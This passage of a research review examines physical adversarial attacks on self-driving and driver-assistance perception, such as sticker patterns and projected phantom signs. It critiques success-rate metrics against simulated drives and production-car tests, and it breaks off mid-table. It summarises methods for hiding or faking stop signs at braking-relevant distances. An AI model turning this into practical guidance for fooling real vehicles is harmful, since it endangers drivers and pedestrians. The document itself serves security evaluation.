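One reason for white-box testing is that a manufacturer can't be sure its model will stay secret, because an employee might leak it or someone might extract it from a car. Security engineers generally assume that an opponent knows how a system works, and tests of defences often do the same. Some driving software, such as Apollo and openpilot, is open-source, so someone attacking a vehicle that runs it may be able to download its models. White-box tests are also easy for a manufacturer to run because it already has its own model's weights.

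Wang and colleagues point out that the most popular commercial sign-recognition systems are closed to outside researchers and that no general method exists for reverse-engineering them. They conclude that research should concentrate more on black-box attacks, and Shen and colleagues also call settings with less access more practical. On this view, an attack's success rate on a public copy of YOLO is weak evidence of how well it would work on a car whose detector may have a different design and training data.

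Both positions are reasonable, but they concern different claims. A white-box test is right for a manufacturer deciding whether a detector is robust enough, provided that the attack is strong. A pattern computed with the weights isn't necessarily the worst case, as RP2's 10.0% at 5 to 10 metres shows. To claim that stickers endanger cars already on the road, a researcher has to go beyond white-box results and show that the pattern transfers.

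Transfer to academic detectors is only partial evidence for that claim. These tests targeted only public models, many trained on the same photographs, and attacks transferred to production cars much less often. But an average transfer rate may understate what a patient attacker could do, because someone who buys or rents the same model of car can try many patterns in private and use only the one that works.

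## How success is measured, from single frames to simulated drives

Most of the success rates in the previous sections are percentages of video frames in which a detector missed a sign or a person. They don't measure how often a car would fail to stop. In some of the simulated drives described below, an attack hid a stop sign in every frame within 10 metres, and the car still stopped at the line every time.

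### Measures of the detector's mistakes

The frame-wise success rate is the share of frames in which an attack works. Some researchers also give a separate rate for each distance band, such as 5 to 10 metres. Separate rates are more useful for driving, because a car has to detect a sign before it reaches a certain point on the road.

In *Seeing isn't Believing*, Zhao's group proposed another measure, the best success rate over any *n* consecutive frames of a video. They used *n* = 100. An attack scores higher if its successes come close together. But a best rate of 90% can still mean that the detector finds the sign in every tenth frame, and the rate doesn't show where on the approach those frames were recorded.

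Studies that use stored photographs often report the drop in average precision instead. Missed objects, false boxes and badly placed boxes can all lower this score, so two attacks with the same score may have different effects. The photographs also have no order in time, so the score can't show whether the misses would be consecutive on a road. *AdvScene* (2026) adds that tests on fixed images can't vary the viewpoint or the camera's path for the same patch in the same scene.

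A study can use a driving simulator and still have these problems. Zhu and colleagues put their patches on trucks in CARLA, produced images from several viewpoints and ran the detector on them, but they didn't test whether a simulated car would brake for the trucks.

### How thresholds, distances and baselines change a headline figure

A frame-wise success rate depends partly on choices unrelated to the pattern, such as the threshold for success. This threshold was a score of 80% in Eykholt's tests on Faster R-CNN and 30% in Chen's. Deng and colleagues tested attacks on models that predict a steering angle on a scale from -1 to 1, and counted an attack as successful if it changed the prediction by more than 0.3. When they raised this threshold, the success rates of all five attacks fell.

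*Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, by Ningfei Wang and others, shows the effects of distance and baseline most clearly. They printed a stop sign with an RP2 pattern, placed it at the roadside and filmed it from 45 down to 4 metres. They divided the approach into nine distance bands, with at least 400 frames in each, and did the same with an unaltered sign. The table shows how often YOLO v2 missed each sign.

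| Distance | Unaltered sign missed | RP2 sign missed |
|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 0% | 41.8% |
| 5–10 m | 0% | 10.0% |
| 10–15 m | 28.7% | 23.8% |
| 15–20 m | 68.7% | 65.4% |
| 20–25 m | 100% | 99.9% |
| 25–45 m (four bands) | 100% | 100% |
| Average of the nine bands | 66.4% | 71.2% |

The researchers report an overall success rate of 71.2% for the attack, averaged over nine distance bands. But YOLO v2 never detected the unaltered sign from more than 20 metres away, so the five bands beyond that distance would count as successes even without an attack. By the same calculation, an ordinary stop sign has a success rate of 66.4%. Without those five bands, the averages are 35% for the altered sign and 24% for the ordinary one. Between 10 and 20 metres, the detector found the altered sign slightly more often than the ordinary one.

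Like an ordinary sign, a patch with a meaningless pattern, such as the noise patch that Thys's group used, can serve as a baseline and expose a misleading figure. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested patches on four models that plan a car's path directly from sensor data. A random texture had a 100% success rate against one model but didn't change the collision rate of any of them, so the success rate alone would have been misleading.

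### Why scattered misses may not matter

Even a high success rate with a good baseline doesn't show that the car would lose track of the sign. Jia and colleagues put the success rate needed to defeat tracking at 98%, a figure that comes from a simple calculation. The attack must succeed in 60 frames in a row. If it succeeds in 59 of them, its success rate is 98.3%, but the one remaining detection can restart the count.

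An attack that makes the detector miss an object in 98% of frames can remove the object's track if the misses fall in a long enough unbroken run. If frames were independent, the chance of *R* misses in a row would be *p* to the power of *R*, where *p* is the attack's success rate per frame. The tracker that Shen and colleagues used deletes a track after 40 misses in a row. Under the same assumption, the chance of 40 misses in a row is about 1.5% if the attack succeeds in 90% of frames and 45% if it succeeds in 98%.

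These figures depend heavily on the tracker. The values of 40 and 60 both come from a research paper's recommendation to keep a track for two seconds. The open-source driving systems Apollo and Autoware.AI use much shorter limits, according to the settings that Ningfei Wang's group took from them. The table gives the chance that a given stretch of frames contains only misses.

| Misses needed to delete a track | 70% success per frame | 90% | 98% |
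|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (Autoware.AI) | 17% | 59% | 90% |
| 6 (Apollo) | 12% | 53% | 89% |
| 40 (Shen and colleagues) | Below 0.001% | 1.5% | 45% |
| 60 (Jia and colleagues) | Below 0.001% | 0.2% | 30% |

As a car approaches a sign, its camera records many overlapping stretches of frames, so the chance of at least one such run is higher than the table suggests. With Apollo's settings, an attack that works in 90% of frames would probably delete the track at some point. However, Wang and colleagues found that many production cars keep a detected sign in memory until they have passed it, a design called spatial memorisation that a later section covers.

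Real misses also come in clusters, which helps an attacker who has to delete an existing track, so the percentages above are probably too low.

Clustered detections are a disadvantage for an attacker who wants to stop a track from starting. Suppose the detector finds the sign in 10% of frames and the tracker needs four detections in a row to start a track. If the frames were independent, the chance of detecting the sign in any given four consecutive frames would be only 0.01%. But if all the detections fall in one part of the approach, the tracker will almost certainly start a track there.

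A low frame-wise rate can also hide a serious attack. Tracker hijacking needs only a few frames, because it moves the detected box instead of just removing it. Jia and colleagues chose the shift δ by solving

$$\max_{\delta}\; \mathcal{M}(\text{box} + \delta,\ \text{track}) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathcal{M} \leq \lambda,\quad \text{IoU}(\text{box} + \delta,\ \text{patch}) \geq \gamma$$

Here 𝓜 is the cost of matching the shifted box to the existing track, and λ is the highest cost at which the tracker accepts the match. The program therefore moves the box as far as it can before the tracker treats it as a different object. The last condition keeps the box close to the patch, where a pattern has the most influence.

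The attack counted as successful if the tracker could no longer match the real object to any existing track once the attack stopped. A single fooled frame was enough in 50% or 30% of cases, depending on how much weight the Kalman filter gave to new detections. Three fooled frames out of 60 would be a frame-wise success rate of 5%, which would count as a failure in most studies. However, the attack consisted only of digital changes to recorded clips.

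### Three stop-sign attacks in a simulated car

With a system-level evaluation, researchers don't have to guess what the tracker and planner will do, but few had done one by 2022. Shen and colleagues found a system-level test in only 16 of the 63 rows (25.4%) in their tables of attacks and defences. For camera object detection, the share was 7.4%, apparently 2 of 27 rows. In comparable surveys of attacks on drones and speech recognition, the shares were 100% and 94%. One reason for the difference is that a self-driving test car can cost $250,000.

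None of the stop-sign attacks in the catalogue had been tested at the system level, so Shen and colleagues tested three of them that way. They built PASS (Platform for Autonomous driving Safety and Security), which connects the driving pipeline described in the first section to SVL, a driving simulator. The simulated car drove along a straight city street towards a stop sign at a junction. They planned 45 combinations of conditions: five speeds from 10 to 30 mph, three times of day (sunrise, noon and sunset) and three kinds of weather (sunny, cloudy and rainy). They ran each combination ten times and averaged the results.

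They generated the *ShapeShifter* sign with its published code and wrote their own version of RP2. Both attacks performed about as well in the simulator as in the original studies. *ShapeShifter* fooled the detector in 12 of 15 positions, compared with 11 in the original paper, and RP2 succeeded in 66.4% of frames, compared with 63.5%. They could not reproduce *Seeing isn't Believing*, so they removed detections at random at the rates its paper reported, which meant that light and weather had no effect on that attack.

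Shen and colleagues measured three outcomes. The stopping rate is the share of runs in which the car stops at all, even if it stops too late. The violation rate is the share in which it crosses the stop line, and the violation distance is how far past the line it goes. The table shows some results for the version of the pipeline that estimates distance from a map. The results for the first two attacks are for sunny weather at noon.

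| Attack | Speed | Sign missed within 20 m | Best rate over 50 frames | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ShapeShifter* | 10 mph | 78.8% | 100% | 100% |
| *ShapeShifter* | 15 mph | 82.2% | 99.8% | 0% |
| *ShapeShifter* | 25 mph | 88.0% | 100% | 0% |
| *ShapeShifter* | 30 mph | 88.7% | 98.0% | 0% |
| RP2 | 10 mph | 51.8% | 100% | 0% |
| RP2 | 25 mph | 42.1% | 54.5% | 0% |
| *Seeing isn't Believing* | 10 mph | 57.4% | 100% | 0% |
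| *Seeing isn't Believing* | 25 mph | 66.2% | 100% | 0% |

RP2 and *Seeing isn't Believing* never caused a violation. *ShapeShifter* caused one in every run at 10 mph and in none at higher speeds. Yet its frame-wise success rate within 20 metres was lowest at 10 mph, so choosing a speed by that rate would have meant choosing one at which the attack caused no violations.

Speed matters because it changes the distance at which hiding has to start, which was about 53 metres in the earlier calculation for 30 mph. For any speed, this distance is

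$$d = v \cdot \frac{R}{r} + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

where *v* is the car's speed, *R* is the number of misses that deletes a track (40), *r* is the number of frames per second (20) and *a* is the deceleration (3.4 metres per second squared). The first term is how far the car travels while the track is still alive, and the second is the braking distance.

| Speed | Travelled during 40 frames | Braking distance | Hiding must start at |
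|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mph | 8.9 m | 2.9 m | 12 m |
| 15 mph | 13.4 m | 6.6 m | 20 m |
| 20 mph | 17.9 m | 11.8 m | 30 m |
| 25 mph | 22.4 m | 18.4 m | 41 m |
| 30 mph | 26.8 m | 26.4 m | 53 m |

At 10 mph, an attack that works over the last 12 metres is enough, and *ShapeShifter* hid the sign in 91% of frames within 10 metres. At 25 mph, the detector would have to miss the sign continuously from 41 metres away. Even within 30 metres, *ShapeShifter* hid the sign in only 69% of frames at that speed.

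The best rate over 50 frames did not predict violations any better. A rate of 100% means that the detector missed the sign in 50 consecutive frames, which is more than the tracker allows, yet most of these runs ended with the car stopping at the line. This is probably because the misses began when the car was already close to the line. A car braking at 3.4 metres per second squared takes two seconds to cover the last 6.8 metres before it stops. If the misses begin within that distance, the car stops before the tracker deletes the sign.

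*ShapeShifter* caused violations at 10 mph when the car relied on its camera alone, but it caused none at any speed when Shen and colleagues added stop signs recorded in the map to the camera's detections. Their detailed results vary the light and weather only at 25 mph, where the attack failed anyway, so they don't show whether it would still work at 10 mph in rain or under a low sun.

### How well the simulator matched a real road

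These results are only useful if the detector responds to a simulated sign roughly as it would to a printed one. Shen and colleagues tested this by putting a printed *ShapeShifter* sign on a closed road and recording 20 approaches with a phone on the windscreen. The car started 300 feet (91 metres) away and drove at 10 mph. They compared the detector's confidence during each approach with that during one simulated approach. The average correlation was 0.75, with a range of 0.62 to 0.80.

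Shen and colleagues call this a strong correlation and consider it sufficient for their purposes. It is encouraging but much weaker evidence than it sounds, because a correlation shows whether two scores rise and fall together, not whether they are equal. If every score in the simulator were 0.2 too low, the correlation would still be perfect, but the detector might miss the sign in the simulator and find it on the road. Detection scores also tend to change as a camera gets closer to a sign, so scores from a simulated and a real approach could correlate fairly well even if the simulator reproduced that change badly.

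The comparison covered one attack, at the only speed at which it had worked, and tested only the detector. Nobody tested whether a real car with the same tracker and planner would have driven through the junction at 10 mph or stopped at 25 mph.

Shen and colleagues argue that a practical attack should work in different environments, including a simulated one. This is partly reasonable, but an attacker only needs the pattern to work on a real road. A pattern that fails in a simulator because of how the simulator draws colours or fine detail could still be dangerous on the road.

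### Patterns designed around the braking distance

Ningfei Wang and others tried to reduce this problem by using detection rates from real videos. For each band in their roadside recordings, they measured how often a detector missed the printed sign. The simulator then supplied correct detections of the sign, and a program randomly removed each one with a probability equal to the miss rate for that band, such as 60%. Tracking, planning and control ran as usual.

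One study tested five combinations of attack and detector at 25, 30 and 35 mph, using RP2, *Seeing isn't Believing* and the attack from *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*. The attacks' average success rate against the detectors was about 45%, but none caused a violation at speeds where the car reliably stopped for an unaltered sign. In one case, the car needed about 15 metres to stop from 30 mph, and YOLO v3 still detected the altered sign in 90.4% of frames at 15 to 20 metres.

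Removing detections at random makes the frames independent, so long runs of misses are rarer than in real video. This could make an attack look weaker than it is. This effect probably doesn't explain the result in the last example, because a detector that finds the sign in nine frames out of ten gives the tracker plenty of detections, however the misses are distributed.

The researchers thought earlier groups had designed their stop-sign attack patterns for the wrong distances, so they did not conclude that such attacks were harmless. They developed two changes, which they call SysAdv, that can be added to existing attacks.

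The first change concerns how large the sign appears in the simulated views. If a sign of width *L* is at distance *D* from a camera with focal length *f*, its width in the image is *s* = *Lf*/*D*. For a car moving at constant speed *v*, with a camera that takes η frames a second, the number of frames in which the sign has a width close to *s* is proportional to

$$\frac{\eta L f}{v s^2}$$

Small sizes are therefore much more common than large ones. Over equally small ranges of width, the camera records 16 times as many frames with the sign about 25 pixels wide as with it about 100 pixels wide. SysAdv gives each size a weight proportional to 1/*s*², whereas earlier programs mostly gave every size in their range the same weight.

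The second change is that SysAdv computes the pattern only for distances at which hiding the sign can affect whether the car stops. It leaves out distances too short for the car to stop in time and those at which the detector can't yet recognize an ordinary sign.

In a simulated test of RP2, computing the pattern for a narrower range of sign sizes raised its average success rate. A pattern computed for signs 30 to 100 pixels wide succeeded in 70.5% of frames, compared with 51.9% for one computed for signs up to 416 pixels wide. The wider-range pattern hid the sign in nearly every frame within 5 metres and beyond 25 metres, but in at most 6.1% of frames between 5 and 20 metres. Apparently, a single fixed pattern could not work well at both the shortest and longest distances without failing at those in between.

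The researchers printed new signs with both changes and repeated the simulated drives. The table gives the violation rates, each from ten runs.

| Attack and detector | Speed | Original pattern | With both changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLO v2 | 25 mph | 0% | 100% |
| *Fooling the Eyes*, YOLO v3 | 25 mph | 0% | 40% |
| *Fooling the Eyes*, YOLO v3 | 30 mph | 0% | 100% |
| *Fooling the Eyes*, YOLO v5 | 25 mph | 0% | 10% |
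| *Fooling the Eyes*, YOLO v5 | 30 mph | 0% | 80% |
| *Fooling the Eyes*, YOLO v5 | 35 mph | 0% | 100% |

The violation rate rose by about 70 percentage points on average. The first change alone raised it by about 20 points, and the second alone by about 28. The 10% figure is one run out of ten, and it required an extra penalty to make the pattern smoother. Without that penalty, the attack on YOLO v5 caused no violations at 25 mph.

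Here the attacks worked better at higher speeds, the opposite of the result in PASS. *ShapeShifter* had to make the car lose a sign it was already tracking, which takes two seconds and is easiest at low speed. The new patterns mostly prevented the car from starting to track the sign. At 35 mph the car needs about 20 metres to stop even with hard braking, so a pattern that works only beyond 20 metres is enough. At 25 mph it can start braking as late as about 10 metres from the sign, and the new YOLO v5 pattern hid the sign in only 4.3% of frames at 10 to 15 metres.

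These distances assume a deceleration of about 6 metres per second squared, much harder braking than the 3.4 used in PASS. In tests on YOLO v5 at 35 mph, the original *Fooling the Eyes* pattern caused no stop-sign violations with the harder braking under any of three tracker settings, but with the gentler braking it caused them in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with Autoware's. The finding that earlier attacks never make a car run a stop sign therefore depends on how hard the car can brake.

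The attack may not have caused all of these violations. Gentle braking from 35 mph takes 36 metres, but YOLO v5 detected even an unaltered sign in only about a quarter of frames at 35 to 40 metres and half at 30 to 35 metres. The comparison of tracker settings includes no runs with an unaltered sign, so we don't know how often the car would have stopped too late without an attack.

The researchers also applied SysAdv to the adversarial T-shirt and measured the collision rate, the share of runs in which the car hit the pedestrian. The rate rose from 47% with the original pattern to 82% with the new one. The 47% conflicts with the paper's general claim that earlier attacks had no system-level effect, which holds only for stop signs. But these results came from patterns added digitally to videos, and the paper gives no collision rate for a pedestrian in an ordinary shirt. In the physical tests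 by Xu's group, the shirt no longer worked well at distances of more than a few metres.

SysAdv is good evidence that the failures in PASS were partly due to how the patterns were designed. But it covers only white-box attacks in simulated drives, and the researchers say the effect on real vehicles remains unclear. SysAdv is also not fully independent of the earlier work, since Qi Alfred Chen of the University of California, Irvine, worked on the tracker hijacking study, PASS and SysAdv.

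### Other ways to judge a drive

Some researchers still focus on short distances. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) measures how long a detector continuously misses a pedestrian close to the car, on the grounds that successful attacks from further away are unlikely to cause serious danger. In a simple physical test, a person wore a patch printed on A4 paper. A small version of YOLO v4 missed the person from 4 metres away until the collision, for more than two seconds. When the person wore blank paper instead, the detector found them with a confidence above 90%.

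The blank paper is a good control. However, a car that takes more than two seconds to cover 4 metres is moving at less than 4.5 mph. At 25 mph, it would cover that distance in 0.36 seconds, and detecting the pedestrian at that point could not prevent the collision. A miss at close range matters when a car is parking or moving off. At normal street speeds, the car has to detect the pedestrian from much farther away, and SysAdv tries to attack detection at that longer range.

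More recent simulations also measure more than whether the car stops. *AdROD* (2026) describes a CARLA simulation in which a car approaches a stop sign with a SysAdv patch, and counts marginal stops separately from missed ones. A system that often only just stops in time may be unsafe even if its violation rate is zero.

The same test varies how often the car processes camera images, to imitate a computer busy with other tasks. Trackers usually count frames, not seconds, so one that needs four detections to start a track takes at least 0.2 seconds at 20 frames a second but at least 0.8 seconds at 5. A car at 30 mph travels almost 11 metres in 0.8 seconds. A slower computer could therefore make the same pattern more dangerous, even if the detector's success rate per frame stayed the same.

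The attacker in an appearing attack wants the car to stop, so a high stopping rate can mean that the attack has succeeded, whereas it means that a hiding attack has failed. *Dynamic Deception* (2026) uses simulated pedestrians with patches on their T-shirts. It first checks whether the detector reports pedestrians or a stop sign, and then whether the car changes its motion and comes to a complete stop.

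Other studies combine several outcomes into one score. *AD²* (2026) tests attacks, including the sound attack Poltergeist, on end-to-end systems that drive whole routes in a simulator. It uses the driving score

$$DS = R \times P$$

where *R* is the percentage of the route that the car completes and *P* is a penalty factor for accidents and broken rules. Hitting a pedestrian gives a factor of 0.5, hitting another vehicle 0.6 and running a stop sign 0.8. A car that completes the route but runs one stop sign therefore scores 80, while a car that gets stuck halfway without breaking any rules scores 50. The score is useful for comparing how well systems drive overall, but it is a poor measure of a stop-sign attack, because the attack that merely blocks the car looks more damaging than the one that sends it through a junction.

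## Tests on production cars

Researchers who test an attack on a production car usually can't see the car's software, so they can only watch which signs it displays and whether it brakes. Such tests are slow and expensive, so few have been done, but they give the most direct evidence of whether an attack threatens ordinary drivers. In the best-known early tests, from 2019 to 2021, researchers mostly reported successes. In a larger test published in 2025, most of the attacks failed.

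### Projected pedestrians and half-second stop signs

Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020), in *Phantom of the ADAS*, tested two advanced driver-assistance systems (ADAS): Autopilot in a Tesla Model X, with two generations of Tesla's hardware, and the Mobileye 630 PRO, an add-on camera that warns the driver of hazards and displays road signs. The researchers used a projector or a screen to show the cameras ordinary pictures of people, cars and road signs, rather than computed adversarial patterns. They called these pictures phantoms because no solid object was present.

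In one test, Nassi and colleagues projected a pedestrian onto a closed road and drove the Tesla towards it with the cruise control set to 18 mph. The car detected a person and braked to 14 mph. It also had forward radar and ultrasonic sensors, but these had no solid object to detect. The researchers suspect that Tesla chose to be cautious and let the car react to obstacles that only the camera detects. Such a policy is reasonable, since ignoring a real pedestrian is far worse than slowing down for a false one, but it means that an attacker has to fool only the camera.

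The researchers then measured how briefly a phantom could appear and still be detected. They put a white screen 2 metres in front of the Tesla and projected stop signs onto it for between one and 24 frames, at 24 frames a second. The car detected every sign that lasted at least 10 frames, or about 0.42 seconds. If they played each video once, this result comes from 120 appearances, and the sign was easy to see at that distance.

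For a more realistic test, Nassi and colleagues inserted a stop sign into one corner of an advertisement for half a second and played it on a 42-inch television on a closed campus road. Autopilot recognised the sign and stopped the car in the middle of the road. Their project website gives the duration as 125 milliseconds, which may be the figure for the Mobileye device. Schneier on Security's *Split-Second Phantom Images Fool Autopilots* (2020) gives an eighth of a second as the time needed to fool that device and 0.42 seconds for the Tesla. The researchers also wrote a program that finds the parts of an advertisement people are least likely to look at, so a driver might never notice the sign.

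These road demonstrations show that a phantom can make a Tesla brake or stop. The published descriptions don't give the number of attempts, so they don't show how often it would happen.

The tests on the Mobileye device were more systematic. In *Spoofing Mobileye 630's Video Camera Using a Projector*, Nassi, Nassi and colleagues fitted the device to a Renault Captur and drove at about 25 km/h towards a traffic sign projected on a screen. The device recognised signs from roughly 5 to 16 metres away, but not signs smaller than 16 centimetres across. It could recognise a sign projected for 100 milliseconds. The researchers made 20 drives for each hour of the day. The attack could work at any hour but worked best in the evening and at night.

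The device accepted signs in the wrong colours, even in black and white, but rejected all seven wrong shapes. The researchers also projected 21 speed limits they considered unrealistic, such as 69 and 180 km/h. The device ignored 15 of these signs and displayed most of the others as a more ordinary limit, for example 60 for a 69 sign. These results only partly support the researchers' conclusion that unrealistic limits mislead the device.

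In the final test, a drone flying beside the car in a town projected a speed-limit sign onto a building. The device displayed 90 km/h on a road where the limit was 30. The device doesn't control the car, so the danger would come from a driver who believed the display.

### Replies from Tesla and Mobileye

The researchers emailed Mobileye and Tesla about their findings between May and October 2019. Threatpost's *Tesla Autopilot Duped By 'Phantom' Images* gives the replies as the researchers reported them. Mobileye said there was no vulnerability because its device had recognised a picture of a road sign as a road sign. Tesla declined to comment because the researchers had changed the car's configuration to use an experimental stop-sign function.

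Tesla's objection is fair for the early stop-sign tests, since customers did not yet have the experimental stop-sign function. It doesn't explain why the car braked for a projected pedestrian. According to the researchers, the function had no influence on that test or on another in which projected lane markings caused the car to steer towards oncoming traffic.

Slashdot's *Split-Second 'Phantom' Images Can Fool Tesla's Autopilot* (2020) quotes a different, later answer from Tesla, that Autopilot is only for fully attentive drivers who have their hands on the wheel and are ready to take over. Yisroel Mirsky, one of the researchers, replied that people don't use it that way. An attentive driver could override a needless stop, but perhaps not before the driver behind had to brake.

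According to an article quoted in Boing Boing's *Autonomous vehicles fooled by drones that project too-quick-for-humans road-signs* (2019), Mobileye's second argument was that its image recognition would be good enough for semi-autonomous cars too, because the cars could check it against other inputs such as GPS.

### Speed-limit signs that a car misread

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues, 2019) used printed patterns instead of phantoms to try to make a car read one speed limit as another. The team worked for Harman, which supplies electronics to carmakers. They had no access to the car's software, so they computed the patterns on classifiers they had trained on photographs of German signs. They used only shades of grey, which could pass for wear or sun damage.

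The researchers expected fewer than 5% of their patterns to transfer to the car, and printing hundreds of full-sized signs would have been expensive. They therefore showed about 1,500 candidates on a television, photographed the screen from 7 to 15 metres away at various angles, and ran a different classifier on the photographs. They kept about 100 patterns that fooled this classifier in more than 90% of the views in which it read the unaltered sign correctly. They then chose by hand which of these to print.

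The researchers put the printed signs around a test track in the Negev desert and drove the car for several laps at 30 to 70 km/h, at different times of day. About 40% of the signs fooled the car, and did so on almost every lap. The researchers counted a sign as a success if the car reported the false limit they had chosen, or if its sign recognition froze for about a minute, an effect they had not expected and could not explain. They counted a sign as a failure if the car didn't react to it at all, although a hiding attack would aim for that result.

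The 40% applies only to signs that had passed two rounds of selection, so an altered sign picked at random would probably work much less often. An attacker could make the same selection, though, and needs only one sign that works. Morgulis and colleagues don't name the car, so nobody else can repeat the test on the same model. They also don't give the number of laps or report a response from the manufacturer.

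### Four recent cars and 30 combinations

In the next large test, Wang and colleagues tried hiding attacks on four production cars. They used three stop-sign attacks that they had rebuilt and also tested on academic detectors. Only two of the six earlier studies they reviewed had tested a production car, and each had tested only one car model.

Wang and colleagues borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years, out of a list of five: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. They informed the manufacturers of their results and agreed with them not to reveal which four they tested or which result belongs to which car, so they call the cars C1 to C4. C1 recognises stop signs, C3 and C4 recognise speed-limit signs, and C2 recognises both.

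The attacks were RP2, *Seeing isn't Believing* and *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*. Wang and colleagues computed each pattern on two surrogates, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, for a stop sign and a 25 mph speed-limit sign. Five pairings of car and sign, three attacks and two surrogates made 30 combinations. They ran each combination three times, for 90 runs in total.

The tests took place on the empty roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons. Each run began about 50 metres from the sign, and the car drove at 5 mph, the highest speed allowed there. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it, which was before passing a stop sign or while passing a speed limit sign. These cars don't display a new speed limit any earlier. All the cars displayed the unaltered signs in every run.

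Two combinations succeeded in all three runs, both against C2's stop-sign recognition. One used RP2 with Faster R-CNN as the surrogate, and the other used *Seeing isn't Believing* with YOLO v5. The remaining 28 combinations never succeeded. *Fooling the Eyes* failed against every car, although the paper had reported success against an unnamed production model.

The overall success rate was therefore 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for the transfer tests in the original papers. The difference is less dramatic than it looks because the 51.6% is a share of video frames, while the 6.67% is a share of whole approaches to a sign. If the car needs to detect the sign only once, an attack that hides it in half of the frames will usually fail, even if the car's detector is no better than an academic one.

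Three runs per combination is also a small sample. A combination that failed all three could still have a true success rate of up to about 63%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Probably few of the 28 had rates near that, because otherwise some of their 84 runs would have succeeded. Wang and colleagues explain that 30 runs per combination would take at least ten hours per car, and the light would change too much in that time for a fair comparison.

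They estimate that the results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This figure is too high because they counted every car sold by five brands but tested only one model from each of four brands. Other models from the same brand may have different cameras or software.

The test location also provides some evidence on Mobileye's argument about GPS. No map could have included temporary signs on the roof of a parking structure, yet all four cars displayed the unaltered signs there, so these models needed only the camera to display a sign. A car that brakes or changes speed by itself in response to signs might still check a map first.

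### How a car remembers a sign

Wang and colleagues investigated why so many attacks failed and found that three of the four cars have spatial memorisation. Once such a car detects a sign, it stores the sign's type and position until it has driven past that position. Ordinary object tracking usually drops an object within about three seconds of losing sight of it.

To test for this memory, the researchers parked the car, showed it a roadside sign for one or three seconds, then removed the sign. After 20, 40 or 60 seconds, they drove past the spot where it had been. If the car had stored a speed-limit sign, the limit appeared on the display as the car passed the spot. If it had stored a stop sign, the symbol stayed on the display until the car had passed. C2, C3 and C4 stored the sign in every trial, even after a minute, while C1 never did.

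This memory makes a hiding attack harder, because a single clear detection anywhere on the approach can defeat it. It makes an appearing attack easier, because the false sign has to fool the car only once. For an altering attack such as the one by Morgulis and colleagues, the result would depend on whether a later reading of the sign replaces an earlier one. If it does, the pattern has to work close to the sign; otherwise, it has to work from further away, when the car first reads the sign.

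### Two success rates that take memory into account

Wang and colleagues turned this reasoning into two measures, SysHA for hiding attacks and SysAA for appearing attacks. They divide the approach into *n* stretches of road and measure the frame-wise success rate *f*ᵢ in each. They then estimate how many separate chances the car has to memorise a sign:

$$m = \frac{d}{v\,t}$$

Here *d* is the length of the approach, *v* is the car's speed and *t* is the shortest detection that the car will remember. A hiding attack has to succeed at every one of these chances, and an appearing attack at only one:

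$$\text{SysHA} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} f_i^{\,m/n}, \qquad \text{SysAA} = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - f_i)^{m/n}$$

Suppose the approach has five stretches, each with one chance to memorise the sign, and an attack works 50% of the time in each. The frame-wise success rate is 50% whether the attack hides a sign or creates one. But it hides a sign for the whole approach only 0.5⁵, or about 3%, of the time, while it creates a false sign at least once 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%, of the time.

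The next table repeats the earlier frame-wise rates for the three rebuilt hiding attacks and adds those for SysHA. The transfer rates are again averages over six academic detectors.

| Attack | White-box, frame-wise | White-box, SysHA | Transfer, frame-wise | Transfer, SysHA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| *Seeing isn't Believing* | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
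| *Fooling the Eyes* | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that calling earlier attacks effective may not be appropriate, even when the attacker has white-box access. This conclusion fits RP2 and *Fooling the Eyes*, but *Seeing isn't Believing* still has a rate of 45.1%, which would be alarming at a real junction.

SysHA also largely solves the problem of distant signs that a detector can't recognise even without an attack. The unaltered stop sign that scored 66.4% in the roadside recordings would have a SysHA of zero, because YOLO v2 found it in every frame within 10 metres.

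The ranking of hiding and appearing attacks also changes. In the white-box tests of *Seeing isn't Believing*, the hiding attack had about three times the frame-wise success rate of the appearing attack, but over the whole approach the appearing attack did better, at 87.6% against 45.1%. For transfer, the figures were 64.2% and 12.4%. Adding the nested pattern from Zhao's group to RP2 raised the frame-wise rate by 22 percentage points, but raised SysAA only from 98.2% to 100%.

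All of these rates for appearing attacks were calculated from tests on academic detectors, because the car tests covered only hiding attacks. The rates are consistent with the phantom experiments, in which a stop sign shown for half a second stopped a Tesla.

### The assumption of independence

Multiplying the rates is correct only if the attack's success in one stretch of road is independent of its success in the next. This is doubtful, because the print, the light and the detector stay the same throughout an approach. In the extreme case, a pattern that works half the time would work throughout half of the approaches and fail throughout the others. Hiding and appearing would then each succeed 50% of the time in the example above, instead of 3% and 97%. At equal rates, hiding could still never be easier than appearing, because an attack that works in every stretch also works in at least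 one.

The average SysHA for the transfer attacks was 12.6%, which Wang and colleagues consider similar to the low success rate on the cars. If every run on the cars had an independent 12.6% chance of success, about ten of the 30 combinations should have given mixed results, with one or two successes in three runs, but none did. The outcome seems to have depended almost entirely on which pattern was used on which car, so a SysHA of 12.6% may mean that a pattern nearly always works against a few detectors and almost never against the rest.

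The low white-box figure for RP2 depends less on this assumption, because YOLO v2 detected the RP2 sign in 90% of frames between 5 and 10 metres. The car would therefore have a detection to store on almost every approach.

The published 6.6% depends on the memory time *t*, which nobody outside the companies knows. The parked-car test showed that one second is long enough for the car to memorise a sign, but Wang and colleagues did not test shorter times. To get the 6.6%, they averaged their results over values of *t* from 0.05 to 1 second and over three speeds from 25 to 35 mph. For a 30-metre approach at 30 mph, their formula gives RP2 a success rate of about 15% if the car needs one second to memorise a sign, and about 2% if it needs half a second.

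### Whether memory explains the failed attacks

Wang and colleagues suggest that spatial memorisation may be a major reason for the low success rate on production cars. Their own results don't fit this explanation well. Each row of the table covers six combinations of attack and surrogate.

| Car | Sign | Remembers the sign | Combinations that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
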